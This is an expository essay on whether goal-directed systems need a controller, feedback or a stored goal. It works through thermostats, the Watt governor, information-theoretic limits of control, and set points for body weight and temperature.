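They identify goal-directed systems with what they call organisations. An organisation is a set of substances that is closed, meaning that its reactions produce nothing outside the set, and self-maintaining, meaning that all its reactions can run without any substance declining. The substances present in any steady state form an organisation, but an organisation doesn't always hold steady. In another of their networks, $a$ copies itself at the rate $ac$, with the help of a catalyst $c$, and decays at the rate $2a$. The two form an organisation because copying can keep up with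 decay, but $a$ holds steady only if $c$ is exactly 2. At 1.9, $a$ dies out, and at 2.1 it grows without limit. Even at 2, removing some $a$ leaves its level permanently lower. An organisation is therefore not necessarily goal-directed in the sense of returning to a condition.

The network with $x$ does return, but it is a weak counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed system needs a controller. Anyone who excludes the marble in the bowl can exclude the network for the same reason. As written, the network also makes $x$ out of nothing, so a real version would need raw material from its surroundings.

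### Sensors, memory and effectors

In *Elements of a cybernetic epistemology*, Nechansky (2009) starts with a working feedback system, adds functional elements such as sensors, memory and effectors, and examines which combinations are necessary for a working goal-orientated system. Nechansky derives a set of design rules from this analysis and uses them to sketch a simple brain.

The heated room illustrates why the combinations matter. An outdoor thermometer is useless unless its reading affects the heater, as is a record of last week's temperatures unless something consults it. If we add a cooler, something has to stop it from running against the heater. *Cybernetics as the science of decision making* (Nechansky, 2011) says that deciding between actions is the central activity of controllers, and argues that more complex decisions need more complex controllers.

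*Elements of a cybernetic epistemology* (Nechansky, 2010), a sequel to the 2009 paper, adds a second controller that evaluates new actions and keeps the ones that come closest to the goal. In the heated room, this controller might try raising $k$ from 0.9 to 1.9 per hour. With 0 °C outside, the room would then settle at 19 °C instead of 18 °C, so the controller would keep the change. Nechansky considers such structures the core of all complex adaptive systems that can develop their own behaviour. Natural selection may be a counterexample. Over many generations, bacteria can become better at surviving heat although no part of the population compares the results, because the bacteria that cope badly leave fewer descendants. Nechansky could answer that a population isn't a single system with behaviour of its own.

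This kind of reasoning can show that one element is useless without another, but not that the first controller was necessary, because it starts with a feedback system that already includes one. It also leaves open whether the elements have to be distinct. In the reaction network, the rate at which $a$ destroys $x$ depends on the amount of $x$, so a single reaction acts as both sensor and effector.

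Self-regulating heating cables, which plumbers run along pipes to prevent freezing, work without a separate thermometer or comparator. Current passes through a plastic whose electrical resistance rises as it gets warmer, so the cable gives off less heat on mild days than on cold ones. The same plastic responds to the temperature and supplies the heat.

### Looking for the boundary

Some theorists don't draw a boundary. Weinstein et al. (2022) model the environment, the body and the nervous system as inseparable parts of one coupled system. Cody expects boundaries to blur in practice too, because the border between the "intelligent" subsystem and the rest may dissolve if an artificial general intelligence and its surroundings keep influencing each other. But being able to model two things as one system, as we can with a car and its driver, doesn't show that there is no boundary between them.

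Joslyn mentions an asymmetry that a physical test could use. If the weather changes, the heater's output changes, but if somebody turns up the heater, the weather stays the same. This is a good way to tell a controller from a source of disturbances, but not from the system it controls, because the heater and the room's temperature affect each other. We also can't use it to identify a controller among the hares and lynxes, because each population responds to the other.

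Another possible test is whether the controller can be removed. A technician can take out a thermostat and leave the room intact, but can't remove the shed's imaginary decision-maker. This test is too broad, however, because a door closer made of a spring and a damper can also be removed, and so can the pipe that connects the room to the water tank. *Control as Interconnection*, a set of lecture slides, would accept such cases, since it treats control as the connection of one system to another and feedback as a special case. That may be the most useful view for an engineer who has to design something to attach, but it gives no reason to put the thermostat and the tank in different classes.

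A false signal does distinguish the thermostat from the tank. If the thermostat's thermometer sits in a cup of water that stays at 17 °C, the heater supplies a constant 2.7 degrees an hour, and when it is 0 °C outside, the room climbs to 27 °C. The heater still warms the room, but it responds to the cup. Nobody can do this to the tank. Its heat flows because the room is colder than the water, so changing what the tank "responds to" also changes where its heat goes. In the thermostat, the controller is whatever lies between the signal and the action. The signal and the heat take different routes, so we can interfere with one route while leaving the other alone.

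By this test, a float valve has a controller, because someone can hold up the float and shut off the water while the cistern is empty. The torpedo that chases a noisemaker also has one, but the marble, the door closer and the reaction network do not. The test also applies to living things. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose when a product of lactose attaches to a protein that otherwise blocks the genes for those enzymes. Biologists routinely get the bacterium to make the enzymes without lactose by adding IPTG, a synthetic molecule that attaches to the same protein but that the bacterium can't digest.

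The heating cable is harder to classify. Its plastic responds only to its own temperature, and anything that warms the plastic tends to warm the pipe too, so it is hard to separate the signal from the heat. If the cable is goal-directed, as its makers' name for it suggests, a goal-directed system can do without a separate controller. A defender of controllers can reply that the cable isn't goal-directed because, like the tank, it only supplies less heat as its surroundings get warmer. But this reply works only if being goal-directed requires a separate signal, which again makes the controller necessary by definition.

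## What must link the controller to the goal?

Whether or not the controller is a separate part, its actions have to suit the goal. For example, a heater meant to keep a room warm has to give more heat in colder weather, not less. Many authors also require feedback during the action on how far the outcome still is from the goal, but a system can act suitably without it. Nagel imagined a Watt governor that was not connected to its steam engine. Bedau quotes him as saying that any engine speed is then compatible with any spread of the governor's arms. But if the engine's load never changes, someone can set the steam valve by hand to the position that gives the right speed. That setting suits the goal even though the valve gets no feedback about the engine's speed.

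### The snake and the frog

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because a goal can't be attained unless signals from it direct the behaviour at some time. Yet on the same page they divided purposeful behaviour into a class with feedback and a class without. A snake's strike at a frog belongs to the class without feedback, because it is probably over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A machine that is set to hit a lamp but can't sense light also belongs to that class.

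The words "at some time" could reconcile the two statements only if signals received before the strike counted as negative feedback. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, so signals from the frog do direct the strike. But under the paper's definition of negative feedback, the error at a given time must control the behaviour, and signals from the goal must restrict outputs that would otherwise overshoot. The snake's look beforehand sets the direction of the strike but restricts nothing afterwards. If the distance between snake and frog counted as an error that controls the strike, every aimed shot would involve feedback, and the snake's strike would no longer belong in the class of behaviour without feedback.

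The machine is a harder case because only the person who aimed the machine received signals from the lamp. The general claim still holds if we count that person as part of the system, but the claim is then about the machine's history rather than its components.

The paper isn't consistent about such cases either. It treats throwing a stone at a moving target as predictive behaviour, which it classifies as a kind of feedback behaviour. But the thrower can't correct the stone's path after releasing it, just as the snake can't correct its strike.

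At the end of the paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful reactions that the error controls. Teleological behaviour therefore requires feedback by definition, but their own examples include purposeful behaviour without feedback. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that information about the target must affect the action at some time. Even this claim assumes that the target could have been somewhere else. If frogs only ever sat in one spot, a snake that always struck there would catch them without looking.

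### Four ways to keep a room warm

The heated room can stay near its goal by feedback, feedforward, buffering or a fixed action, and only two of these need a sensor.

| Method | In the heated room | What it must sense | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | thermostat | the outcome | the reading is wrong, or the correction comes too late |
| Feedforward | heater with an outdoor sensor | the disturbance | something else disturbs the room, or the heater's settings misjudge the effect |
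| Buffering | thick walls, or a tank of warm water | nothing | the disturbance is too large or lasts too long |
| Fixed action | heater with one output | nothing | circumstances differ from those it was set for |

Feedforward can fail even when its sensor works perfectly. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and somebody removes the insulation, so the room loses heat twice as fast, with $a = 0.2$ per hour. The feedforward heater still supplies 2 degrees an hour, the right amount for the insulated room, and the temperature falls from 20 °C to 10 °C. A heater with a fixed output of 2 would give the same result. The room with the thermostat falls only from 18 °C to 16.4 °C, because the thermostat doesn't rely on a figure for the insulation.

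A heater that adds the two outputs together does better than a heater that uses only one of them. With the old walls it holds the room at exactly 20 °C, and without the insulation the room settles at 18.2 °C.

The usual problem with feedback is delay. Someone in a cold shower who keeps turning the tap until the water feels right will turn it too far, because hotter water is still on its way through the pipe. The snake's strike is an extreme case, because it is over before feedback can arrive. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that continuous feedback is still more effective when the goal moves. A homing torpedo may still hit a ship that turns, whereas the snake misses if the frog jumps during the strike.

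### Does there have to be an error first?

Conant and Ashby called control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method". An error-controlled regulator receives information about a disturbance only after the disturbance has acted on the rest of the system. In control by cause, the regulator gets that information directly. Citing earlier work by Conant, they argued that control by error must leave some variation in the outcome, whereas control by cause can in principle be perfect.

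Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow. When its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but this reflex can act only after the blood has cooled. If an experimenter puts a sensitive temperature recorder in the brain and blows ice-cold air past the animal, the recorded temperature rises without falling beforehand. The nervous system has detected the cold at the skin and acted before there was an error. Conant and Ashby conclude that the error-controlled reflex is only a reserve.

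The room example shows why an error seems unavoidable. If the thermostat kept the room at exactly the same temperature in all weather, the thermometer would always give the same reading, so the heater would always give the same heat. But a fixed output can't hold the room steady when the weather changes. The thermostat can raise the heater's output from 1.8 degrees an hour to 2.7 only if the room cools from 18 °C to 17 °C.

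This argument assumes that the heater responds only to the present reading. An integral controller, which adds up past errors, can keep supplying extra heat after the error is gone. The room then settles at the same temperature in both kinds of weather, though it must first cool for a while. With this kind of controller, Conant and Ashby are right about the room's temperature over the whole period but not about the temperature it settles at.

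A bigger limitation is that Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which counts any variation as a failure. The tenant might be content with anything from 17 to 19 °C. The thermostat keeps the room in that range in all weather from −10 to 10 °C, by responding to differences in temperature that the tenant doesn't mind. Control by error can therefore also be perfect by Conant and Ashby's other criterion, that every outcome should lie in the good set.

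Control by cause is perfect only if the sensors detect every cause and the controller responds correctly to each. When a cow drinks a bucket of icy water, its blood cools but its skin does not, so sensors in the skin miss the change. The reflex that Conant and Ashby call a reserve then has to correct the blood temperature.

### What a bit of information is worth

Touchette and Lloyd first stated a limit on what sensing can add in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, and returned to it in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. They call a controller open-loop if its action is independent of the system's state beforehand, and closed-loop otherwise. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the result, calls the two "blind" and "sighted". By this definition, the snake's strike is closed-loop because its direction depends on where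 the frog is, although in 1943 it was the standard example of behaviour without feedback.

Let $X$ be the state before the action, $C$ the state of the controller and $X'$ the state afterwards. The controller's information about the system is the mutual information $I(X;C) = H(X) - H(X \mid C)$, the amount by which learning $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$. Touchette and Lloyd prove that

$$\Delta H_{closed} \leq \Delta H_{open}^{max} + I(X;C)$$

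where $\Delta H_{closed}$ is the fall in entropy, $H(X) - H(X')$, that the closed-loop controller achieves. $\Delta H_{open}^{max}$ is the largest fall that any blind action could achieve from any initial distribution of states. Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

The proof treats a sighted controller as a set of blind ones. Once the controller has its reading, it takes a single action on whatever uncertainty is left, so on average

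$$H(X' \mid C) \geq H(X \mid C) - \Delta H_{open}^{max}$$

The outcome is at least as uncertain for someone who doesn't know the reading as for someone who does, so $H(X') \geq H(X' \mid C)$. Combining these inequalities and subtracting both sides from $H(X)$ gives the bound.

For example, suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can press a button to switch it. (Touchette and Lloyd use an abstract bit that the controller can flip or leave alone.) The goal is for the lamp to be off. The lamp's initial entropy is 1 bit, and a controller that can't see the lamp can't reduce it, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off whether or not the controller presses the button. A perfect light sensor supplies 1 bit of information, so the controller can press the button only when the lamp is on, which reduces the entropy to zero.

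If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the lamp ends up on 10% of the time. The remaining entropy is

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

so the controller has removed 0.53 bits. The sensor supplied exactly that much information, $1 - 0.47$.

Now suppose that the sensor is always wrong. The lamp's state can still be inferred from the sensor's reading, so the sensor supplies a full bit of information, and the controller again reduces the entropy to zero. Touchette and Lloyd count this controller as optimal too, but it always leaves the lamp on. It has all the information it needs but misses the goal every time, because its rule pairs each reading with the wrong action.

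The right rule also depends on how noisy the sensor is. A crane might have to move a load to a mark on a rail, using a sensor whose random error has the same variance as the load's position, with both following a bell curve. If the crane moves the load the full distance that the sensor reports, the final position is as uncertain as the initial one. If it moves the load half that distance, the variance halves, which is the most that the sensor's half bit of information allows.

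Sometimes the controller needs no information. If the lamp's button can only switch it off, pressing it removes the whole bit of uncertainty without a sensor. Here $\Delta H_{open}^{max}$ is 1 bit, so the bound allows the full reduction even when the controller has no information about the lamp.

The bound can also fail to detect information that a controller needs. *Goal directed optimisation requires information*, a 2026 post, gives the example of someone who has to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it isn't. Someone who always stays at home is certain to fail, and because the outcome is certain, this useless policy reduces entropy as much as any other. Touchette and Lloyd's bound therefore can't show that a person who nearly always goes out correctly equipped has any information about the weather. But if the chance of rain is 50%, succeeding 99% of the time requires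 at least 0.92 bits of that information.

The post replaces entropy with the distance between the actual outcomes and a goal distribution, and proves a similar bound with a correction term. This version does show that the person has information about the rain. It also covers unpredictable goals, such as those of a poker player, who would be easy to exploit if certain hands always led to the same bet. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports another extension, by Delvenne and Sandberg, to convex cost functions.

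The bound is hard to apply to a thermostat mainly because it covers only a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak. That version guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit, and other strategies may break it, because the formula leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. Touchette and Lloyd also point out that a controller acting continuously is correlated with the system even if it senses nothing, because its past actions helped produce the present state. They suggest counting only newly gathered information.

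### What counts as feedback?

Arguments about whether feedback is necessary need a definition of it. Wimsatt (1970) complained in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that the concept had not received the critical attention it deserved. Taylor and Scheffler had attacked the 1943 paper's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", but both sides accepted the concept of feedback "on more or less intuitive grounds".

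Those intuitions don't settle the cases that matter most here. In the room with the tank of water, the room's temperature affects the flow of heat from the tank, which affects the room's temperature, and this loop reduces deviations. If that counts as negative feedback, so does the cooling of a cup of tea, and we learn little about goals by finding feedback. If negative feedback requires a separate signal, the thermostat has negative feedback and the tank doesn't, but the self-regulating heating cable is again a doubtful case.

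It can also be unclear whether a signal indicates an error or a cause. The cold that the cow's nerves detect is a cause if the outcome we care about is blood temperature, but an error if the outcome is skin temperature.

The 1943 definition has the further problem that it mentions a goal, since the error is an error "with reference to a relatively specific goal". Thomas W. Simon's *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) observes that most philosophers who had discussed words like "goal" and "purpose" had tried to show that other terms could replace them. If "feedback" is one of those terms, defining it by reference to a goal makes the explanation circular.

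We could define negative feedback as any loop that reduces deviations, but that would include the tea. We could instead define the error as the difference between a sensed quantity and a reference value, which excludes the tea but assumes that the system has a reference value.

### Controlling what is perceived

William Powers held that only effects on its own inputs can matter to a control system. On this view, the system controls the quantity it senses, not its output. In 1978, Powers listed four blunders that he said had held back cybernetics in psychology, including the failure to describe control from the behaving system's point of view.

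*Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) gives the example of a thermostat, which senses only the temperature at its own sensor, not the snow on the roof or the fire in the bedroom. Over a winter, that temperature hardly changes, while the fuel bill varies a great deal. Someone looking for the cause of the heating in the sensor's readings would find little correlation, but the heating would follow the weather outside, which the thermostat never senses.

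A small experiment shows that the thermostat controls its sensor's reading, not the room's temperature. When it is 0 °C outside, the room and the reading are both at 18 °C. If a desk lamp then keeps the sensor, and nothing else, 3 degrees warmer than the room, the heater cuts back. The room settles at 15.3 °C, 2.7 degrees cooler than before, while the reading rises by only 0.3 degrees, to 18.3 °C.

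Powers turned this kind of disturbance into a general method called the test for the controlled variable. An experimenter disturbs a quantity the system might be controlling and sees whether the system opposes the change. In the foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems*, Richard Marken says that behaviour has many results and an observer has to find out which ones the organism controls.

This view also corrects the 1943 phrase "signals from the goal", which already failed to fit the person searching for a pin that wasn't there. A thermostat set to 25 °C in a room at 10 °C gets its signal from the room's current temperature.

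Yin draws partly on the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein to argue that organisms need feedback. A walker's movements depend on the wind and the slope as well as on the nerves, so repeating the nerve signals that took the walker home yesterday would not work today. Bernstein thought that ten identical sets of impulses to a runner's muscles would produce ten different, ugly steps. To control an arm without feedback, the brain would have to account for the weight of each part, the changing leverage of the joints and much else in real time.

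This is good evidence that walking and reaching depend on sensing. But Yin goes too far in claiming that a thermostat could not control a room's temperature by predicting disturbances, even with a very powerful computer. The heater with an outdoor sensor holds the room at exactly 20 °C as long as its figure for the walls is right and the weather is the only disturbance. Powers and Yin could reply that this isn't control, because the heater doesn't sense the temperature it is meant to keep steady. That definition of control makes feedback necessary, but leaves open whether a goal-directed system needs control in their sense.

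### When sensing becomes necessary

If one available action would meet the goal in every set of circumstances that might arise, a system that always takes that action will always succeed, and it needs no information. If no single action would, a system can always succeed only by acting differently in different circumstances, so its actions must depend on the circumstances, whatever mechanism produces the dependence.

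To keep the room between 16 and 20 °C in all six kinds of weather, the two-setting heater's controller only has to detect whether the night is one of the three milder kinds. If all six kinds are equally likely, this takes 1 bit of information, whereas identifying the exact outside temperature would take about 2.6 bits.

Even this bit doesn't have to come from a sensor. If it were always 0 °C outside in winter and 10 °C in summer, a clock with a calendar could set the heater to 2 degrees an hour in winter and 1 in summer, and the room would settle at 20 °C in both seasons. This would work because whoever set the clock knew the seasons' temperatures. Sensing becomes necessary when different circumstances require different actions and nothing fixed in advance determines which action is right, as in an unseasonable frost. The room with the tank meets this need without a separate sensor, because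 the flow of heat itself changes with the room's temperature. Whether that counts as sensing is the same question as whether it counts as feedback.

A system needs reports on the outcome during the action in fewer cases. It needs them only when something changes after the action begins, the change calls for a correction, and the system has no other way to learn of it. A torpedo chasing a ship usually needs such reports, but it could do without them if someone on the ship's bridge were radioing the captain's orders to it.

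The remaining link is therefore that the controller's actions depend on the circumstances in a way that brings about the goal. This dependence is provably necessary whenever no single action would work in all the circumstances. The requirement that it suit the goal is nearly true by definition, since the goal is whatever condition the system tends to reach. Neither point requires anything inside the controller to represent the goal. The person who set the calendar clock wanted a room at 20 °C, but the clock holds only two dates and two heater settings.

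## Must the goal be represented inside the system?

The calendar clock can keep a room at 20 °C although nothing in it stands for that temperature. In a thermostat, the position of the dial stands for it. Turning the dial from 20 to 15 °C changes the temperature the room moves towards without changing the sensor, the heater or the walls. The dial's position is the thermostat's reference value and also a simple goal representation, which is an internal state that stands for the goal and that the rest of the system uses as such. The best-known control device without a dial is James Watt's governor for the steam engine.

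### The Watt governor

An engine that drives a row of sewing machines speeds up when some of them stop and slows down when they start again. The governor keeps these changes small. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day*, goes through the mechanism part by part:

1. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle.
2. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise.
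3. A linkage connects the arms to the valve that lets steam into the engine. Rising arms partly close the valve.
4. With less steam, the engine slows down. The arms then drop, which opens the valve again.

Let $\varphi$ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and $\omega$ the engine's speed. The angle changes according to

$$\frac{d^2\varphi}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi - \frac{g}{l}\sin\varphi - r\frac{d\varphi}{dt}$$

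where $n$ is the gearing between engine and spindle, $l$ the length of the arms, $g$ gravity and $r$ the friction at the hinges. Once the arms stop rising or falling, this reduces to $\cos\varphi = g/(l n^2\omega^2)$. With arms 40 cm long and a spindle that turns as fast as the engine, the arms stand at 60° when the engine makes 67 turns a minute, and at 52° when it makes 60.

It is hard to say which speed is this governor's goal. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve must open wider. That requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly. Farm Collector's *Of Engines, Governors and Nomenclature*, a letter about the ordinary flyball governor, likewise says that at any one setting, more load means less speed. Our engine might run at 67 turns a minute with a few sewing machines and at 60 with many. These speeds depend partly on the length of the arms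 and the shape of the linkage, but also on gravity. On the Moon, the arms of an identical governor would reach 60° at only 27 turns a minute.

### Van Gelder's argument

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a mind might work without representations. His slogan for the wider view, in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), is that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems". To show what the governor lacks, he described a computer doing the same job. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (Hutson, 2021) sets out the steps. The computer measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to change the pressure and the valve, adjusts the valve and starts again. It needs numbers that stand for the actual speed, the desired speed and the pressure. The governor has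 no such numbers, and its parts all move at once.

Van Gelder considered the obvious reply, that the angle of the arms stands for the engine's speed, attractive but misleading. Two equations, one for how the speed moves the arms and one for how the arms affect the speed, describe everything the device does without using the concept of representation. Bechtel answered that the equations don't explain why Watt put the arms there. Without the arms, the valve would have no access to the engine's speed, and Watt chose them because a linkage can use their angle.

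Bechtel also uses an analysis by Nielsen, who solved the equation above for the speed:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\dfrac{d^2\varphi}{dt^2} + \dfrac{g}{l}\sin\varphi + r\dfrac{d\varphi}{dt}}{\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi}}$$

The exact speed can be calculated from the arms' angle, its rate of change and its acceleration, so the equation gives what the moving arms represent. But a rigid linkage sets the valve's opening by the angle alone. On Bechtel's account, a representation needs a user, and the valve doesn't combine the three quantities to work out the speed.

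Hutson also covers van Gelder's other objections and Bechtel's replies. Van Gelder objects that a mere correlation between angle and speed isn't representation. Bechtel agrees, but points out that the valve uses the angle as an indicator of the speed. Van Gelder also objects that the correlation is imperfect, because the arms lag behind the engine. Bechtel replies that misrepresentation is still representation, and a map of last year's roads is still a map. Finally, the arms and the engine influence each other continuously, which van Gelder thought "much more subtle and complex" than one thing standing for another. But a thing can stand for something it also affects, as a general's map of enemy positions does.

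In 2003, Pim Haselager and colleagues raised the further doubt that talk of representation might help people understand the governor, while the governor itself might contain only moving parts. Bechtel replies that a controller couldn't regulate something without carrying information about it. Hutson thinks people resist this because the arms push the valve by force, whereas we expect a representation to inform. An electrical speed sensor and a motor could replace the arms and pass on the same information, which suggests to Hutson that the information is real.

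The arms can misrepresent the engine's speed, which also supports Bechtel's view. If someone holds them up while the engine is running slowly, the valve closes as it would for a fast engine, and the engine slows further.

### The actual speed and the desired speed

In Bechtel's scheme, the angle represents the engine's actual speed, not the desired speed, and the valve uses that representation. Van Gelder's computer has a number for the desired speed, but nothing in the governor corresponds to that number. So even if Bechtel is right about the angle, the governor is still a counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed system represents its goal. It is a convincing one because nearly everyone in this literature accepts the governor as a control system.

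The linkage only passes on the arms' movement, and no part of the governor uses it to represent a speed, even if the engineer who chose it had 67 turns a minute in mind. A defender of goal representations could say that the linkage represents the desired speed because a different linkage would hold the engine at a different speed. But a different load would also do that, and nobody thinks that the sewing machines the engine drives represent its goal.

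The contrast with the thermostat is less sharp than it looks, because engineers also built adjustable governors. *Improvement in governors for steam and other engines*, an American patent, describes one that lets the engine work "at any required speed". If turning a screw changes the speed the engine holds, the screw's position does the same job as the thermostat's dial. If the screw then rusted solid, the engine would run exactly as before, and so would an engine built without a screw. As long as the goal stays the same, an observer can't tell from a system's behaviour whether it has a reference value.

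### A tank that keeps its level

Physiologists have had a version of this argument for half a century, over whether the body stores its targets. Their usual illustration is a body of water. Suppose that 12 litres a minute run into a tank, and that a tenth of whatever is in the tank runs out each minute. (Flow through a real hole follows a slightly different rule, but the argument is the same.) If $V$ is the volume in litres, then

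$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 12 - 0.1V$$

The tank settles at 120 litres, where 12 litres run out each minute. If someone scoops out 40 litres, the outflow drops to 8 litres a minute and the level starts to rise. After ten minutes the tank is 15 litres short, and after half an hour only 2. If someone pours in 40 litres instead, the extra water drains away just as quickly.

So the tank holds a steady level and resists changes to it, but nothing in it records 120 litres as a target. That figure is the inflow divided by the fraction that drains each minute. With an inflow of 15 litres a minute, the tank would settle at 150 litres and resist changes to that level.

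David Wirtshafter and John Davis called such a level a settling point in 1977, when they applied the idea to body weight. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, explains in engineering terms that a set point is an input to a system and a settling point is an output. In Wirtshafter and Davis's model, a constant stimulus to eat, $s$, works against feedback of strength $h$, and weight rises towards $s/h$. The tank's level, 12 divided by 0.1, has the same form.

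In freezing weather, the heated room's equation can be written $dT/dt = 18 - T$, just like the tank's. The thermostat still has a dial, but its setting enters the equation only through the number 18. A system's return to the same level after a disturbance is therefore no evidence that it stores a target.

Wirtshafter and Davis used a related point to argue against set points. A thermostat of this kind never quite reaches its setting in cold weather. If an animal's weight also differs from its supposed set point, why call that value a set point? One answer is that the thermostat's dial exists, and turning it changes the room's temperature, even if the room never reaches the 20 °C setting. But to give this answer for body weight, a researcher would have to find the animal's equivalent of the dial.

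The tank can't show that goal-directed systems do without representations, because anyone who excludes the marble will exclude the tank too.

### Does the body store a target weight?

In 1953, Gordon Kennedy suggested that body fat produces a signal that the brain compares with a target. A mismatch would change how much the animal eats or how much energy it uses. Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release and the brain detects, seemed to be this signal when it was discovered in 1994.

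*Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) shows how a body with no target could look as if it had one. In its example, a person who weighs 70 kg eats and uses 12 megajoules (MJ) a day, then goes on a diet of 9 MJ. The person loses weight, and a smaller body needs less energy, so expenditure falls until it reaches 9 MJ and the weight loss stops. When the person goes back to 12 MJ a day, the original weight slowly returns. Weight here behaves like the level in the tank, with food as the inflow and energy use as the outflow. It returns to 70 kg without a target, though an observer might conclude that the body had been defending that weight.

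This also weakens the popular argument that people match eating to energy use so closely that they must have a very accurate regulator. Speakman and colleagues estimate that an average western European man of 45 uses 5,180 MJ a year and gains about half a kilogram, so he eats only 0.27% more energy than he uses. But in a tank whose level has settled, inflow and outflow match perfectly without a regulator. Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani (2025), in *Body weight regulation models in humans*, note that most adults' weight varies by less than 5%, which can be explained without feedback on eating or energy use.

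Other evidence does point to active regulation. In the Minnesota starvation experiment, which Ancel Keys and colleagues published in 1950, volunteers lost a quarter of their weight. When the restrictions ended, they ate more than they had before the experiment and gained weight fast. A later analysis found that the overeating depended partly on how much fat and lean tissue each man had lost. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes the opposite case. After experimenters stop overfeeding animals through a tube, the animals continue to eat less until they return to their old weight. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days.

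The simple tank can't explain these results, because its inflow never responds to its level. But an inflow that does respond doesn't need a target either. Suppose that appetite falls steadily as fat increases, while the amount of fat a body can support rises with the amount it eats. On a graph, the two lines cross at one point, and the animal settles there. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* explains a large set of rodent experiments this way. Exercise, for example, shifts one of the lines, so the animal ends up with less fat but eats more. In this model the animal actively regulates its fat, but no part of it needs to store the crossing point.

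Experiments on brain damage are ambiguous in the same way. Rats with damage to one part of the hypothalamus keep a lower weight and return to it after a disturbance, as if their set point had been lowered. Geary reports Wirtshafter and Davis's answer that a weaker response to food, or stronger feedback, would have the same effect. Damage to another part makes rats fat on ordinary food, but these rats weigh the same as healthy ones when the food tastes bad enough, which the set-point theory doesn't readily explain.

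Speakman and colleagues also object that people gain weight when they marry, go to college or move from Asia to the West. If the set point moves every time, they say, it isn't "set". This objection doesn't rule out stored references in general, since a thermostat's reference moves whenever someone turns the dial. The theory's bigger problem is that it can explain any weight unless someone can measure the set point separately from the weight.

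In an alternative model, the body has an upper and a lower weight limit, with little or no regulation in between. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues propose to test this against a single set point by overfeeding or underfeeding people who start at different weights, since only a single set point would make everyone compensate. They also say that nobody knows which quantity the body regulates, though it could be weight, fat, lean tissue or stored carbohydrate. Geary wrote in 2018 that a neural set point for weight had yet to be discovered. The evidence supports feedback on eating, at least after large weight losses or gains, but it hasn't established that the body stores a target weight.

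### Body temperature and the missing thermostat

With temperature, researchers can at least put a number on the set point. Sunagawa and Takahashi (2016), in *Hypometabolism during Daily Torpor in Mice*, studied torpor, a state in which a hungry mouse saves energy by letting its body cool for some hours. They kept mice at air temperatures from 8 to 24 °C, removed their food for a day, and recorded their body temperature and oxygen use. They assumed that a mouse produces heat in proportion to the gap between its set point $T_R$ and its body temperature $T_B$, and loses it in proportion to the gap between $T_B$ and the air temperature $T_A$. When the two balance,

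$$T_B = \frac{H\,T_R + G\,T_A}{H + G}$$

where $H$ is the strength of the heating response and $G$ is how easily heat escapes. This is the heated room's formula with different letters.

In air at 12 °C, the mice's lowest body temperature averaged 35.4 °C normally and 27.4 °C in torpor. Sunagawa and Takahashi estimate that the set point, $T_R$, fell by only 3.79 °C, too little to explain the eight-degree drop by itself, while the strength of the heating response, $H$, fell by 91.5%. The torpid mice's body temperature also varied more with the air temperature, by about 0.26 °C for each degree instead of 0.04, as one would expect from a weaker heating response. *Turn it off and on again*, a review, reports that hibernating marmots seem to lower both quantities, but it qualifies its mention of the set point with "if indeed, one exists".

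That caution is reasonable, because $T_R$ is the temperature at which the fitted line reaches zero heat production. Sunagawa and Takahashi call it theoretical, and they didn't look for it in the brain. The same method would give a set point of 20 °C for both the room with the thermostat and the room connected to a tank of water, where 20 °C is only the temperature of the water.

The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky denies that the body needs such a comparison. In a passage quoted in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, he describes "independent thermoeffector loops", each with its own sensors and its own response. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* adds that sweating and the other responses each have a threshold, and that the body's usual temperature results from their combined action. A room with one device that heats below 19 °C and another that cools above 21 °C would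 likewise stay near 20 °C, though neither device contains that figure. The thresholds may themselves be reference values or fixed properties of nerve cells, like the length of the governor's arms.

Fever is better evidence for an adjustable target. Someone with a rising fever shivers and asks for blankets at 38 °C, a body temperature at which they would normally sweat. Something inside the body has changed, but it could be one central value or the thresholds of several separate responses.

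### Goals that change

The best case for representation starts from systems that pursue different goals at different times, like the feverish patient. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* contrasts a cruise control with a human driver. Anyone can change the cruise control's speed setting by pressing a button, but a driver asked to slow down may do so, ignore the request or speed up to annoy the passenger.

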